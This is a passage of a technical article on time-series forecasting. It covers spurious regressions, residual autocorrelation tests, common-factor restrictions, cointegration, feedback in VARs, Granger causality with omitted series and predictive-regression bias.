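| 2 | 15 | 1,164 | 894 |
| 3 | 14 | 1,264 | 1,301 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,279 | 1,270 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,274 | 739 |
| 6 | 11 | 1,500 | 375 |

One quarter ahead, the equation's mean squared error was two and a half times that of the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast starts from the index's current level, whereas the equation starts from the level implied by car production and commodity prices. When the errors resemble a random walk, most of this quarter's error carries over into the next, and the equation does not correct for it.

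The two methods tied at three and four quarters, and the no-change forecast was clearly more accurate at five and six. The results at the longer horizons are less reliable than they look, because the squared error of a no-change forecast of a random walk should grow in proportion to the horizon, yet here it was no larger at six quarters than at one. That is probably luck, since there were only 11 overlapping forecasts from one stretch of market history. Still, the equation had no clear advantage at any horizon, and its squared error one quarter ahead was about twice its residual variance in the fitted data, as one would expect if its correlations had arisen by chance.

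### What the residuals reveal

Box and Newbold found no sign that Coen, Gomme and Kendall had examined the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values. The standard check at the time was the Durbin-Watson statistic. If $e_t$ is the residual at time $t$, it is

$$d = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T}(e_t - e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t^2} \approx 2(1 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ is the autocorrelation of the residuals at lag 1. A value near 2 means no autocorrelation at that lag, a value near 0 strong positive autocorrelation, and a value near 4 strong negative autocorrelation. The statistic was highly significant for the original share-index equation and not significant for any of Box and Newbold's alternatives.

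Granger and Newbold cite a published regression with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a $d$ of 0.093, which implies a residual autocorrelation of about 0.95. They argue that an equation with strongly autocorrelated residuals must be misspecified, however high its $R^2$. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock for 1947 to 1962. In levels, the corrected $R^2$ was 0.99 and $d$ was 0.59, but the fit disappeared in year-to-year changes, where the corrected $R^2$ was −0.03 and $d$ was 2.21.

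The Durbin-Watson statistic covers only lag 1, and its usual critical values do not apply when the previous value of the outcome is among the predictors. A quarterly model could have strong autocorrelation at lag 4 and still pass. Portmanteau tests instead combine the residual autocorrelations $r_k$ at the first $m$ lags into one statistic. The best-known version, by Ljung and Box, is

$$Q = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{T-k}$$

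*Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2026) extends this family with a joint test for short-term and seasonal autocorrelation.

A wrong equation can still have white-noise residuals. In Granger's example, a noisy reading stands in for the true driver. Every series is white noise, and so are the residuals from the regression on that reading. Residual checks can detect neglected dependence on the past, but not a missing driver that leaves no autocorrelation in the residuals.

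A failed check of the errors doesn't show which model to use instead. *Misspecification Testing*, a 2012 post on the philosophy of statistics, calls it a fallacy to treat evidence against white-noise errors as evidence for AR(1) errors, which are only one of many ways observations can depend on the past.

### Three repairs and one general equation

Granger and Newbold list three usual repairs: assume AR(1) errors, add the previous value of the outcome as a predictor, or replace every series with its changes. All three are special cases of one dynamic regression,

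$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + b_0 x_t + b_1 x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise. Here $x_t$ stands for whatever value of the predictor the forecaster will have when forecasting $y_t$, such as car production six quarters earlier.

To see how AR(1) errors fit in, suppose that $y_t = \beta x_t + u_t$ and $u_t = \rho u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. Since $u_{t-1} = y_{t-1} - \beta x_{t-1}$, substitution gives

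$$y_t = \rho\,y_{t-1} + \beta x_t - \rho\beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is the general equation with $a = \rho$, $b_0 = \beta$ and $b_1 = -ab_0$. Econometricians call the last condition the *common-factor restriction*, because the same operation, subtracting $a$ times the previous value, then applies to both $y$ and $x$.

| Model | Restriction on the general equation |
|---|---|
| Static regression with white-noise errors | $a = 0$ and $b_1 = 0$ |
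| AR(1) errors | $b_1 = -ab_0$ |
| Previous outcome as a predictor | $b_1 = 0$ |
| Differencing | $a = 1$ and $b_1 = -b_0$ |

The common-factor restriction requires the whole effect of $x$ on $y$ to arrive immediately. If $x$ rises permanently by one unit, $y$ rises by $b_0$ at once and eventually by $(b_0 + b_1)/(1 - a)$, and the restriction makes these two numbers equal. An advertising campaign that built up sales over several months would violate the restriction. The second repair instead makes the effect build up gradually, at a rate fixed by $a$.

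Hendry and Mizon (1978), in *Serial Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance*, argued that analysts should test for a common factor before imposing one. Mizon (1995) objected more strongly to automatic correction in *A simple message for autocorrelation correctors: Don't*, showing that the usual estimation method can settle on the wrong coefficients even when the errors really are AR(1). Mizon proposed instead starting with a general model of the observed variables and simplifying it.

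### When automatic correction works

*Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* (McCallum, 2010) defends the correction. In simulations of unrelated random walks with 50 observations each, the usual 5 percent test was significant for 67 percent of the pairs. Almost all of these regressions had a Durbin-Watson statistic below 1, which McCallum argued no careful researcher would accept. Re-estimating them with AR(1) errors lowered the false positive rate to 9 percent, and to 5 percent with 1,000 observations. For unrelated AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.8$, the correction lowered the rate from 34 to 6 percent.

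The correction worked less well on unrelated random walks with noise added. With errors modeled as AR(1), the false positive rate was 17 percent for 50 observations and still 13 percent for 1,000. Allowing the error to depend on the previous innovation as well, as Box and Newbold had done, lowered the rates to 14 and 5 percent, respectively.

McCallum and Mizon reached opposite conclusions because they studied different problems. If two series are unrelated, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are both zero, and the common-factor restriction holds for any value of $a$. AR(1) errors are therefore a reasonable safeguard against chance correlations. The restriction can fail when $x$ has a real effect on $y$, particularly a gradual one.

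McGuirk and Spanos (2004), in *Revisiting Error Autocorrelation Correction*, simulated related series in two settings, one that satisfied the restriction and one that did not. In both, the true coefficient was 0.749 on the first of two predictors and 0.589 on the previous outcome. The lagged value of the first predictor had a coefficient of −0.441 in the first setting, as the restriction requires, and −0.936 in the second, where the outcome also affected the predictors one step later. The table shows the average estimate of the 0.749 coefficient over 10,000 samples of 100 observations and, in parentheses, how often a 5 percent test rejected the true value.

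| Estimated model | Restriction true | Restriction false |
|---|---|---|
| Static regression | 0.750 (15%) | 0.020 (99%) |
| AR(1) errors | 0.750 (5%) | 0.873 (92%) |
| General dynamic regression | 0.750 (5%) | 0.752 (5%) |

When the restriction was false, the AR(1) correction gave a different wrong answer. The general regression was reliable whether or not the restriction held. When it did hold, the general regression's estimates were hardly more variable than those of the AR(1) model, even with 25 observations. The difference in variability would be greater with many predictors.

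McGuirk and Spanos also proved that, if the predictors are unrelated to the errors at every date, a model with AR(1) errors rules out feedback, meaning that the past of $y$ does not help to predict $x$. They suggest testing for feedback in a VAR before correcting for AR(1) errors. In samples of 50 observations where the restriction was false, this test rejected it 99 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the traditional likelihood-ratio test.

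The same simulations show the weakness of the Durbin-Watson test. In a variant with a smaller coefficient on the previous outcome, it detected a problem in only 0.2 percent of samples of 100 observations. The lag-1 residual autocorrelation was negative on average, and the rejection rate suggests that the test checked only for positive autocorrelation. A regression of the residuals on the current and previous values of the observed variables detected the problem every time.

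Even the general equation is restrictive. Pollock (1989), in *Lagged Dependent Variables Distributed Lags and Autoregressive Residuals*, points out that $a$ governs both how long the effect of $x$ lasts and how long the effect of a shock lasts. Pollock calculated what happens in very large samples when the two differ sharply. The effect of $x$ faded by 15 percent a period, a coefficient of 0.85, while each shock carried over with a coefficient of −0.4. The estimate of $a$ was 0.13, far from both. The estimated long-run effect of $x$ was about 2 instead of 6.7, and the variance of the one-step forecast error was 1.34 instead of 0.75.

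Adding $y_{t-2}$ lowered the error variance to 1.01. Pollock prefers to give the two parts of the model separate parameters. The example is extreme, since few economic series have such opposite dynamics. Further lags would lower the variance more if there were enough data to estimate them.

Another common response is to adjust the standard errors for autocorrelation and leave the equation unchanged. In *On Robust Inference in Time Series Regression*, Baillie, Diebold and colleagues (2022) object that this ignores the predictive information in the errors. The share-index equation would have produced the same poor forecasts with corrected standard errors. Baillie and colleagues recommend regressing $y$ on the current value of $x$ and the past values of both, which is the general equation with more lags.

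### Differencing and cointegration

Differencing would have worked well for the share index, because the index's errors were close to a random walk. Differencing loses some accuracy on a persistent series that returns to its mean. The no-change forecast of an AR(1) series has a one-step error variance $2/(1+\phi)$ times the best possible, which is 3 percent higher when $\phi = 0.95$ and 33 percent higher when $\phi = 0.5$. The ratio approaches two as the forecast horizon grows.

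The loss can be more serious when two series wander but stay close to each other. For example, a commodity's price may follow a random walk in each of two cities, while trade between the cities prevents the gap between the prices from growing indefinitely. Such series are *cointegrated*, meaning that each behaves like a random walk but some linear combination of them is stationary.

Subtracting $y_{t-1}$ from both sides of the general equation and collecting terms gives the *error-correction* form:

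$$\Delta y_t = b_0\,\Delta x_t - (1-a)\left(y_{t-1} - \kappa x_{t-1}\right) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \kappa = \frac{b_0 + b_1}{1-a}$$

Here $\Delta$ means the change since the previous period. The term in large parentheses is last period's gap between $y$ and its long-run relationship with $x$, and a fraction $1-a$ of the gap closes each period. A regression in changes leaves this term out. Nothing is lost if there is no stable long-run relationship, but if there is one, the regression omits information about whether $y$ is currently too high or too low.

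For example, let $x$ be a random walk whose steps have variance 1, and let $y_t = x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is white noise with variance 1. The best forecast of $y_{t+1}$ is the error-correction forecast, $x_t$, with an error variance of 2. The no-change forecast has an error variance of 3 because it treats the temporary gap $u_t$ as permanent. Regressing the next change in $y$ on the latest change in each series reduces this to 2.5, and further lags reduce it more but require extra coefficients. Ten steps ahead, the error variances are 11 for the error-correction forecast and 12 for the no-change forecast, so the proportional benefit is much smaller than at one step.

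Error correction also carries a risk that differencing avoids. Suppose a new tax permanently raises the normal gap between $y$ and $x$ from 0 to 5. Forecasts of $y$ based on $x_t$ will then be too low by 5 on average in every period until someone re-estimates the model, while the no-change forecast will be too low by that amount only in the period when the gap shifts.

Unrelated series can also appear to have a long-run relationship. Least squares picks the combination of the series with the smallest variance, so the residuals from two unrelated random walks look more stationary than they are. Tests for cointegration, such as Engle and Granger's, therefore use stricter critical values than tests on a single series. In the share-index data, a random walk could easily have produced the errors' estimated AR(1) coefficient of 0.82 (standard error 0.10), because such estimates are too low on average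 in short, detrended series. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the gap between the series slowly closes.

### Several equations at once

A forecaster with a VAR has to check the residuals of all its equations together, because each equation's residuals may look like white noise on their own even when one equation's residuals help predict another's. *Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests* lists multivariate tests for this, from Hosking's in 1980 to De Gooijer's in 2023.

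Moriya and Noda (2026), in *Finite-Sample Properties of Model Specification Tests for Multivariate Dynamic Regression Models*, study the related problem of testing a theory that restricts several regressions at once. Their main application is a model of share returns, which implies that the constant in every equation is zero. They extend Baillie and colleagues' approach by regressing each outcome on the predictors and the past values of all outcomes and predictors, without imposing a common factor. They then use the estimates to remove the predictable part of the errors and re-estimate the equations jointly.

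They compared this method with others in three settings: predictors and errors had no dynamic link, past errors affected the predictors, or influence ran in both directions. The simulations had five or ten equations, two or four predictors, and between 100 and 800 observations. When past errors affected the predictors, the standard finance test and a test with autocorrelation-robust standard errors both rejected true hypotheses far too often. When influence ran in both directions, tests that corrected only the errors also failed badly, because past predictors then help determine the errors and the common-factor restriction no longer holds.

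The new estimator approached the true coefficients in all three settings as the sample grew, but the basic test built on it rejected true hypotheses too often. Moriya and Noda corrected this with a bootstrap, which simulates many samples from the fitted model, with the hypothesis imposed, to find how large the test statistic gets by chance. The corrected test had close to the intended false positive rate in all three settings and kept good power to detect false hypotheses.

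These results apply only to stationary series with a fixed number of lags, so they do not cover random walks like the share index. A forecaster would first have to difference such series or establish that they are cointegrated. The simulated tests also concern the constants in the equations, so a good result does not show that the equations contain the right predictors or lags.

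## Correlations that feedback creates between series and within one series

The share-index correlations largely disappeared once Box and Newbold allowed for autocorrelated errors. Feedback produces correlations that remain after this correction, however large the sample, because they are true properties of the process. They can still mislead a forecaster, since many occur at lags where neither series directly affects the other.

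### Two series that drive each other

Suppose that $y$ depends only on last period's $x$, and $x$ only on last period's $y$:

$$y_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

The two noise terms are independent white noise with variance 1. Neither series has any direct effect on its own future. But $x_{t-1}$ equals $0.8\,y_{t-2} + \eta_{t-1}$, and substituting this into the equation for $y$ gives

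$$y_t = 0.64\,y_{t-2} + (\varepsilon_t + 0.8\,\eta_{t-1})$$

The term in parentheses is white noise, because no two periods share a shock. Considered alone, $y$ is therefore an autoregressive process with a coefficient of 0.64 at lag 2, and its autocorrelation at that lag is also 0.64. A high value of $y$ raises $x$ one period later, which raises $y$ one period after that. The autocorrelation is 0.41 at lag 4, after two passes through this loop, and zero at odd lags, because $y$ affects itself only after an even number of periods.

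The same loop affects the cross-correlations. Both series have the same variance, $1/(1-0.64)$, or about 2.78, so the correlation between $y$ and the previous value of $x$ equals the coefficient, 0.8. The correlation between $y$ and $x$ three periods earlier is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, although $x$ has no direct effect on $y$ at that lag.

| Possible predictor of $y_t$ | Correlation with $y_t$ | Coefficient in the full equation |
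|---|---|---|
| $x_{t-1}$ | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| $y_{t-2}$ | 0.64 | 0 |
| $x_{t-3}$ | 0.51 | 0 |
| $y_{t-4}$ | 0.41 | 0 |
| $y_{t-1}$ or $x_{t-2}$ | 0 | 0 |

These correlations are useful for forecasting. Without any predictor, the variance of the one-step forecast error is 2.78. Using only past values of $y$ lowers it to 1.64, and using $x_{t-1}$ lowers it to 1, the variance of the noise. Once $x_{t-1}$ is in the equation, adding $y_{t-2}$ and $x_{t-3}$ does not improve the forecast.

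The advantage of observing $x$ depends on the horizon. Two steps ahead, the best forecast of $y_{t+2}$ is $0.64\,y_t$ whether or not the forecaster observes $x$, so the error variance is 1.64 in both cases. Three steps ahead, observing $x$ again lowers the error variance, from 2.31 to 2.05.

A forecaster who picks lags from a plot of the correlations would probably include $y_{t-2}$, $x_{t-3}$ and $y_{t-4}$ along with $x_{t-1}$. With 100 observations, each unnecessary coefficient raises the expected squared forecast error by about 1 percent, so this mistake does little harm in a small model but much more in a VAR with many series. Using $y_{t-2}$ in place of $x_{t-1}$ raises the error variance by 64 percent.

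The loop produces cycles when one of the two effects is negative. If a high $y$ lowers $x$, with a coefficient of −0.8, while a high $x$ still raises $y$, the autocorrelation of $y$ is −0.64 at lag 2 and 0.41 at lag 4, so $y$ tends to rise and fall about every four periods. A forecaster who sees only $y$ might look for a seasonal cause that does not exist.

A series can have this sort of autocorrelation without feedback. Suppose $x$ is an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.8$ that $y$ does not affect, and $y$ still equals $0.8\,x_{t-1}$ plus noise. Then $y$ inherits an autocorrelation of 0.51 at lag 1 from $x$. Only the equation for $x$ distinguishes the two cases, because past values of $y$ help to predict $x$ when there is feedback but not otherwise.

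Feedback also makes chance correlations larger. If two unrelated series each have the autocorrelations of $y$, Bartlett's formula gives their sample correlation 2.4 times the variance it would have with independent observations, so 100 observations are equivalent to about 42 independent pairs.

### Correlations at every lag

The two-series calculation extends to any VAR with one lag. Put the series into a vector $z_t$, the coefficients into a matrix $A$ and the variances and covariances of the noise into a matrix $\Sigma$, so that $z_t = A z_{t-1} + e_t$. Let $\Gamma(k)$ be the matrix of covariances between $z_t$ and $z_{t-k}$, with each series measured from its mean. Multiplying the VAR equation by the transpose of $z_{t-k}$ and taking averages gives

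$$\Gamma(0) = A\,\Gamma(0)A' + \Sigma, \qquad \Gamma(k) = A^k\,\Gamma(0)$$

where $A'$ is the transpose of $A$. The first equation determines the variances and the same-period covariances. The second gives the covariances at every later lag.

In the example, $A$ has 0.8 in its two off-diagonal positions and zeros on the diagonal, while $A^2$ has 0.64 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Even powers of $A$ therefore produce the autocorrelations, and odd powers produce the cross-correlations. In general, each entry of $A^k$ is the sum of the effects along every path of exactly $k$ steps from one series to another or back to itself. A zero in $A$ means that a direct effect is missing, but the same entry can be nonzero in higher powers of $A$.

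The gaps at alternate lags in the example are unusual. If each series is 0.3 times its own previous value plus 0.6 times the other's previous value, again with independent noise of variance 1, the equations give the following correlations.

| Lag | $y$ with its own past | $y$ with the past of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

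All the direct effects are at lag 1, but the correlations decline too slowly for a plot to show this. The two series also have a same-period correlation of 0.65, although neither affects the other within a period and their shocks are independent. A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *Methods of Investigating Causal Relationships Between Time Series* (1982), reports a similar limit from artificial data, where correlations recovered the order of the lags reasonably well only if the generating process was not too complex.

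### What each series looks like on its own

Feedback also affects the models that forecasters fit to single series. In the 0.8 example, a one-lag VAR became a two-lag model of $y$. More generally, each series in a multivariate process often has its own *ARMA(p, q)* model, which combines $p$ lags of the series with $q$ lags of its innovations. Zellner and Palm (1974) showed this in *Time series analysis and simultaneous equation econometric models*, building on work by Quenouille, and called these models "final equations", Tinbergen's term.

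Cubadda, Hecq and Palm (2009), in *Studying co-movements in large multivariate data prior to multivariate modelling*, give the derivation for a VAR. Let $L$ be the operator that shifts a series back one period, and write the VAR as $\Phi(L) z_t = e_t$, where $\Phi(L) = I - AL$ if there is one lag. Multiplying both sides by the adjugate of $\Phi(L)$, the matrix that equals its inverse times its determinant, gives

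$$\det[\Phi(L)]\,z_t = \mathrm{adj}[\Phi(L)]\,e_t$$

The determinant is a scalar polynomial in $L$, so each series now depends only on its own past and on a combination of shocks. With $n$ series and $p$ lags, each series follows at most an ARMA($np$, $(n-1)p$) process, which is ARMA(2,1) for two series and one lag.

The 0.8 example has no moving-average term because the combined shocks happen to be white noise. In the example with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.6, the single-series model is

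$$y_t = 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 0.27\,y_{t-2} + u_t - 0.22\,u_{t-1}$$

where the innovation $u_t$ has variance 1.38, compared with 1 for a forecast that uses both series. The equation for $x$ has the same coefficients. In any VAR the autoregressive side is the same for every series, because it comes from the one determinant.

The orders grow quickly, so four series with two lags imply models as large as ARMA(8,6). Economists who fit single series usually find much smaller models adequate. Cubadda and colleagues summarize two explanations from Wallis (1977), *Multiple Time Series Analysis and the Final Form of Econometric Models*. Some factors may appear on both sides of the equation and cancel, or some coefficients may be too close to zero to detect. They add that series often share a few common movements. If the four series had a single common cycle, their models would shrink to ARMA(2,2) at most.

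A short single-series model is not evidence against feedback. A long one can result from a short loop through other series, so it does not show that the series has a long memory of its own.

Leaving series out of a VAR has a similar effect, because the remaining series need not follow a VAR (Düker, Matteson and colleagues, 2024, *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models*). They follow a VARMA process, which also contains past innovations, and a VAR fitted to them may need many lags to approximate the effect of those innovations.

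Measurement error can also make indirect lags useful. In the 0.8 example, suppose the forecaster has only a reading of $x$ with independent noise of variance 1. The best forecast of $y_t$ is then 0.4 times the latest reading plus $0.32\,y_{t-2}$, with an error variance of 1.32. The lag-2 value of $y$ improves the forecast because it helps to correct the reading of $x$, but it still has no direct effect on $y_t$.

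Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, simulated the same problem with five series in a chain. Each series affected itself and the next one at lag 1, which gives nine true coefficients, and every observation contained measurement noise. A VAR with three lags fitted to 200,000 observations had 50 nonzero coefficients. The LASSO still kept 25, including several at lags 2 and 3. Sampling error is small with that many observations, so the extra coefficients mostly come from the measurement noise.

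### Granger causality with three series

Granger defined causality as an improvement in prediction. By this definition the 0.8 example contains feedback, because the past of $x$ lowers the error variance for $y$ from 1.64 to 1, and the past of $y$ does the same for $x$. In a correctly specified VAR with independent variation in every series, $Y$ Granger-causes $X$ if at least one lag of $Y$ has a nonzero coefficient in the equation for $X$.

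With a third series $Z$, the answer can depend on whether the analysis includes it. Hsiao (1982), in *Autoregressive modeling and causal ordering of economic variables*, classified the possibilities. Song and Taamouti (2018), in *A better understanding of Granger causality analysis*, restate the definitions, which separate three patterns:

- *Indirect causality*: $Y$ helps to predict $X$ when the forecaster uses only those two series, but not when $Z$ is included. $Y$ helps to predict $Z$, and $Z$ helps to predict $X$.
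- *Type II spurious causality*: again $Y$ helps only when $Z$ is missing, but now $Z$ helps to predict both $Y$ and $X$.
- *Type I spurious causality*: $Y$ helps only when $Z$ is included. $Y$ helps to predict $Z$, and $Z$ helps to predict $X$.

For indirect causality, suppose rainfall $Y$ affects pasture growth $Z$ one month later, and pasture growth affects milk production $X$ a month after that:

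$$Z_t = 0.8\,Y_{t-1} + \zeta_t, \qquad X_t = 0.8\,Z_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

For type II, consider breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, which Elvira uses to illustrate a hidden common driver. Let breathing $Z$ affect heart rate $Y$ after one step and blood pressure $X$ after two:

$$Y_t = 0.8\,Z_{t-1} + \zeta_t, \qquad X_t = 0.8\,Z_{t-2} + \xi_t$$

Heart rate then appears to lead blood pressure even though it does not affect it. Granger's example of a noisy reading is similar, but there the driver affects $Y$ immediately, so its past does not predict $Y$, whereas Hsiao's definition requires that it does.

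For type I, let $Y$ be the outdoor temperature, $Z$ the heating and $X$ the indoor temperature, all measured from their usual levels. Outdoor temperature takes two hours to get through the walls. The heating responds to it after one hour and warms the room an hour later:

$$Z_t = -Y_{t-1} + \zeta_t, \qquad X_t = Y_{t-2} + Z_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

The heating exactly offsets the weather, so $X_t = \zeta_{t-1} + \xi_t$, and the indoor temperature is uncorrelated with the outdoor temperature at every lag. The table gives the one-step error variances for $X$, assuming that the driving series and all the shocks are independent white noise with variance 1.

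| Pattern | Past of $X$ only | With $Y$ | With $Z$ | With $Y$ and $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Type II spurious | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Type I spurious | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The name "type I spurious causality" is misleading for a forecaster. Outdoor temperature really does affect the room, and leaving it out raises the error variance from 1 to 1.5. Hsiao called the relationship spurious because it vanishes when the analyst uses less information. Hsiao's definition of direct causality requires $Y$ to improve the forecast whatever information is used, which is too strict for choosing predictors. A forecaster who screened candidates by their cross-correlations with indoor temperature would discard outdoor temperature.

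Indirect causality and type II both lead to using $Z$ and dropping $Y$ when forecasting one step ahead. They differ in what happens if someone changes $Y$. Irrigating the pasture as if it had rained would eventually raise milk production, but changing the heart rate would not affect blood pressure. Elvira draws this distinction between a hidden intermediate step, where the effect is real but indirect, and a hidden common cause, where there is no effect.

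One month ahead, rainfall adds nothing to a forecast of milk production that already uses pasture growth, but two months ahead it is the only useful predictor and lowers the error variance from 2.05 to 1.64. Renault and Dufour (1998), in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series*, note that Granger causality usually refers to forecasts one period ahead, and that Lütkepohl proposed in 1993 to define noncausality as the absence of predictability at every horizon. Dropping rainfall after a one-step test would lose information needed for the two-month forecast.

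### Which series to include

Simulations show that tests on two series at a time cannot tell whether one series affects another only through a third or also directly. *Granger Causality*, a review for neuroscientists, generated 500 sets of 100 observations from a system where $Y$ affected $X$ only through $Z$, and another 500 from a system where $Y$ also affected $X$ directly. Tests on $X$ and $Y$ alone gave nearly the same result for both systems. Tests that included $Z$ found almost no remaining influence of $Y$ on $X$ in the first system and a clear influence in the second.

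A missing driver can create the appearance of feedback. Suppose a hidden AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.9$ and innovations of variance 1 affects both $X$ and $Y$ one period later, each with a coefficient of one and its own noise of variance 1. The past of $X$ is a noisy measurement of the hidden series, and the past of $Y$ adds a second one. Adding $Y$ to the forecast of $X$ therefore lowers the error variance from 2.48 to 2.29, and adding $X$ to the forecast of $Y$ does the same. In a long enough sample, tests will find that each series Granger-causes the other, although neither affects the other. *Tail Granger causalities and where to find them* (2020) reports this result in simulated networks where one central series drove several others. When the central series was left out, pairwise tests found links in both directions between series that did not interact.

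In a 1982 paper on non-causality due to omitted variables, Lütkepohl argued, according to Song and Taamouti's summary, that leaving out relevant variables can create or hide Granger causality between two series. Lütkepohl concluded that finding the causal structure requires all the relevant variables, but recognized that such large models are hard to build.

*Causality and forecasting in incomplete systems* (1997) compares two-variable and three-variable VARs. It finds that, in the most general case, leaving out the third series changes neither the causal conclusions nor the forecasts if that series does not cause either of the other two, even if it responds to them. In the rainfall example, a forecaster of pasture growth can therefore leave out milk production but not rainfall.

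Adding variables can also hide a relationship. If two interest rates move almost identically and both help to predict inflation, each may add nothing once the other is in the model. Testing each rate separately in that model would suggest that both links are spurious. *Non-Causality Due to Included Variables* (2017) analyses this case and recommends testing the two predictors together before dismissing either.

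### Money, credit and income

Analysts often do not know which third series matters. Song and Taamouti tested whether money and credit affect income indirectly, using 135 monthly American series from January 1959 to May 2016. They measured income by industrial production, money by the M1 money stock, and credit by commercial and industrial loans or by the securities that banks held. They replaced the unknown $Z$ with the first principal component of the data, the weighted combination of the series that accounts for the most variation.

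Money failed the first condition for indirect causality, because it did not help to predict income even in a two-variable model. For commercial loans the results were:

| Condition tested | p-value |
|---|---|
| Loans predict income in the two-variable model | 0.073 |
| Loans predict income once the component is included | 0.562 |
| Loans predict the component | 0.039 |
| The component predicts income | 0.0005 |

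They concluded that credit affects income indirectly. To find the channel, they repeated the tests with each of the 135 series in place of the component. For loans, 18 series met all the conditions, and 11 were interest rates or gaps between interest rates. For bank securities, 14 met them, mostly from the interest-rate and housing groups. Fackler's 1985 study, which used far fewer variables, had also identified interest rates as the link, though it found an indirect role for money too.

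This is modest evidence. The relationship between loans and income was significant only at the 10 percent level, and at 5 percent loans would have failed the same condition as money. The test found no remaining direct effect (p = 0.562), but one may still exist. The tests also did not check whether the component predicts loans. If it does, the data could reflect a common driver instead of an indirect effect, since lower interest rates could raise both borrowing and, later, output.

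Song and Taamouti's worked examples also appear to be swapped. In their example of indirect causality, $Y$ has a direct effect on $X$ that offsets the effect through $Z$, which is closer to type I by their definitions. Their example of type I is a chain from $Y$ through $Z$ to $X$, which is indirect. This does not affect the tests on money and credit, which follow the definitions.

### Data from regulated systems

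The heating example is a simple case of a controlled process. Factories also adjust their inputs to keep output on target, and central banks change interest rates in response to inflation. Data from such processes contain both the effect of the input on the outcome and the controller's response to the outcome. Box and MacGregor warned in 1974 that methods designed for data without feedback can identify the wrong model, because a cross-correlation may reflect the controller's response.

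Suppose a room keeps 80 percent of any deviation from its target temperature and the heating acts one period later, while the controller turns the heating down when the room is warm:

$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + u_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad u_t = -0.8\,y_t + n_t$$

Here $y$ is the temperature, $u$ is the heating and $n$ is variation in the heating that does not depend on the temperature. Let $e_t$ and $n_t$ be independent white noise with variances 1 and 0.25. Substituting the controller's equation into the room's gives $y_t = n_{t-1} + e_t$. Feedback can hide a series' dependence on its own past as well as create it. In this case the controller has removed all the autocorrelation from the temperature, even though a deviation in an unheated room would last for several periods.

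The strongest cross-correlation is −0.87, between temperature and heating in the same period. The controller produces this negative correlation, so it is not evidence that heating cools the room. At the lag where heating affects temperature, the correlation is only 0.22. A regression of temperature on the previous period's heating alone gives a coefficient of 0.24, although the true effect is 1.

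A regression that also includes the previous temperature recovers both coefficients, 0.8 and 1, in a large sample because $n$ moves the heating independently of the temperature. If the controller followed its rule exactly, $u_{t-1}$ would always equal $-0.8\,y_{t-1}$ and the two predictors would be perfectly collinear. Coefficients of 0.8 and 1 would then fit no better than 0 and 0. Tight control can therefore produce collinearity as well as misleading correlations.

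Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, studied when engineers can recover the process from such records without knowing the controller's rule or adding test signals. They compared two methods. The direct method fits the equation for the process by minimizing its forecast errors, as the regression above does, and works even if the controller's rule changes over time. The joint method first models the input and output together, much as a VAR does, and then solves for the process. It requires a fixed linear rule and some noise in the controller, but the analyst does not have to specify the form of the equations in advance. Both methods depend on assumptions about the noise. If $e_t$ were autocorrelated, for example, the heating would respond to a disturbance that was still affecting the room, and the simple regression would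 be biased.

As long as the controller keeps its rule, a forecaster who ignores the feedback loses a moderate amount of accuracy. The best forecast of the temperature from its own past is zero, which has an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for the full equation. If someone switches the heating off, the temperature becomes an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.8$. The error variance of the zero forecast then rises to 2.78, while that of the full equation, with $u$ set to zero, stays at 1.

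## Biased coefficients when a predictor responds to the outcome's shocks

In the heated-room example, a regression with the right lags recovers the true coefficients in a large sample. In a short sample, its estimates can be biased even if the equation is correct and its errors are white noise. This happens when a shock to the outcome also moves later values of the predictor. The best-studied case is forecasting stock returns, where the bias is often as large as the effects researchers look for.

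### Strict exogeneity

A predictor is *strictly exogenous* if it is unrelated to all past, present and future errors. For a predictor $x$ and errors $u$, this means that $E[u_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_n] = 0$ for every $t$. Forecasters can usually count only on the weaker condition that $u_t$ is unrelated to the values of $x$ up to $t-1$.

Feedback violates the stronger condition but not the weaker one. Suppose a shop raises next month's advertising whenever this month's sales are unexpectedly high. The shop knows each month's advertising before it sees that month's sales, so advertising is a legitimate predictor. But next month's advertising is correlated with this month's error.

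The least-squares slope shows why this matters:

$$\hat\beta = \beta + \frac{\sum_t (x_{t-1}-\bar x)\,u_t}{\sum_t (x_{t-1}-\bar x)^2}$$

The average $\bar x$ includes values of $x$ that come after $u_t$. If $u_t$ affects those values, $x_{t-1}-\bar x$ is correlated with $u_t$ even though $x_{t-1}$ is not. The denominator also contains these later values. The second term therefore no longer averages zero, and the slope estimate is biased.

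### Stambaugh's system

Stambaugh (1999), in *Predictive Regressions*, analysed the bias for a return $y$ and a predictor $x$, such as the dividend yield (dividends divided by price):

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad x_t = \theta + \rho x_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here $\rho$ is the persistence of the predictor. The pairs of shocks $(u_t, v_t)$ are independent over time, but $u_t$ and $v_t$ are correlated with each other. When share prices jump, the return is high and the dividend yield falls in the same month. Taylor (2023), in *Research Methods in Financial Econometrics*, estimates the correlation at −0.98 for monthly US data.

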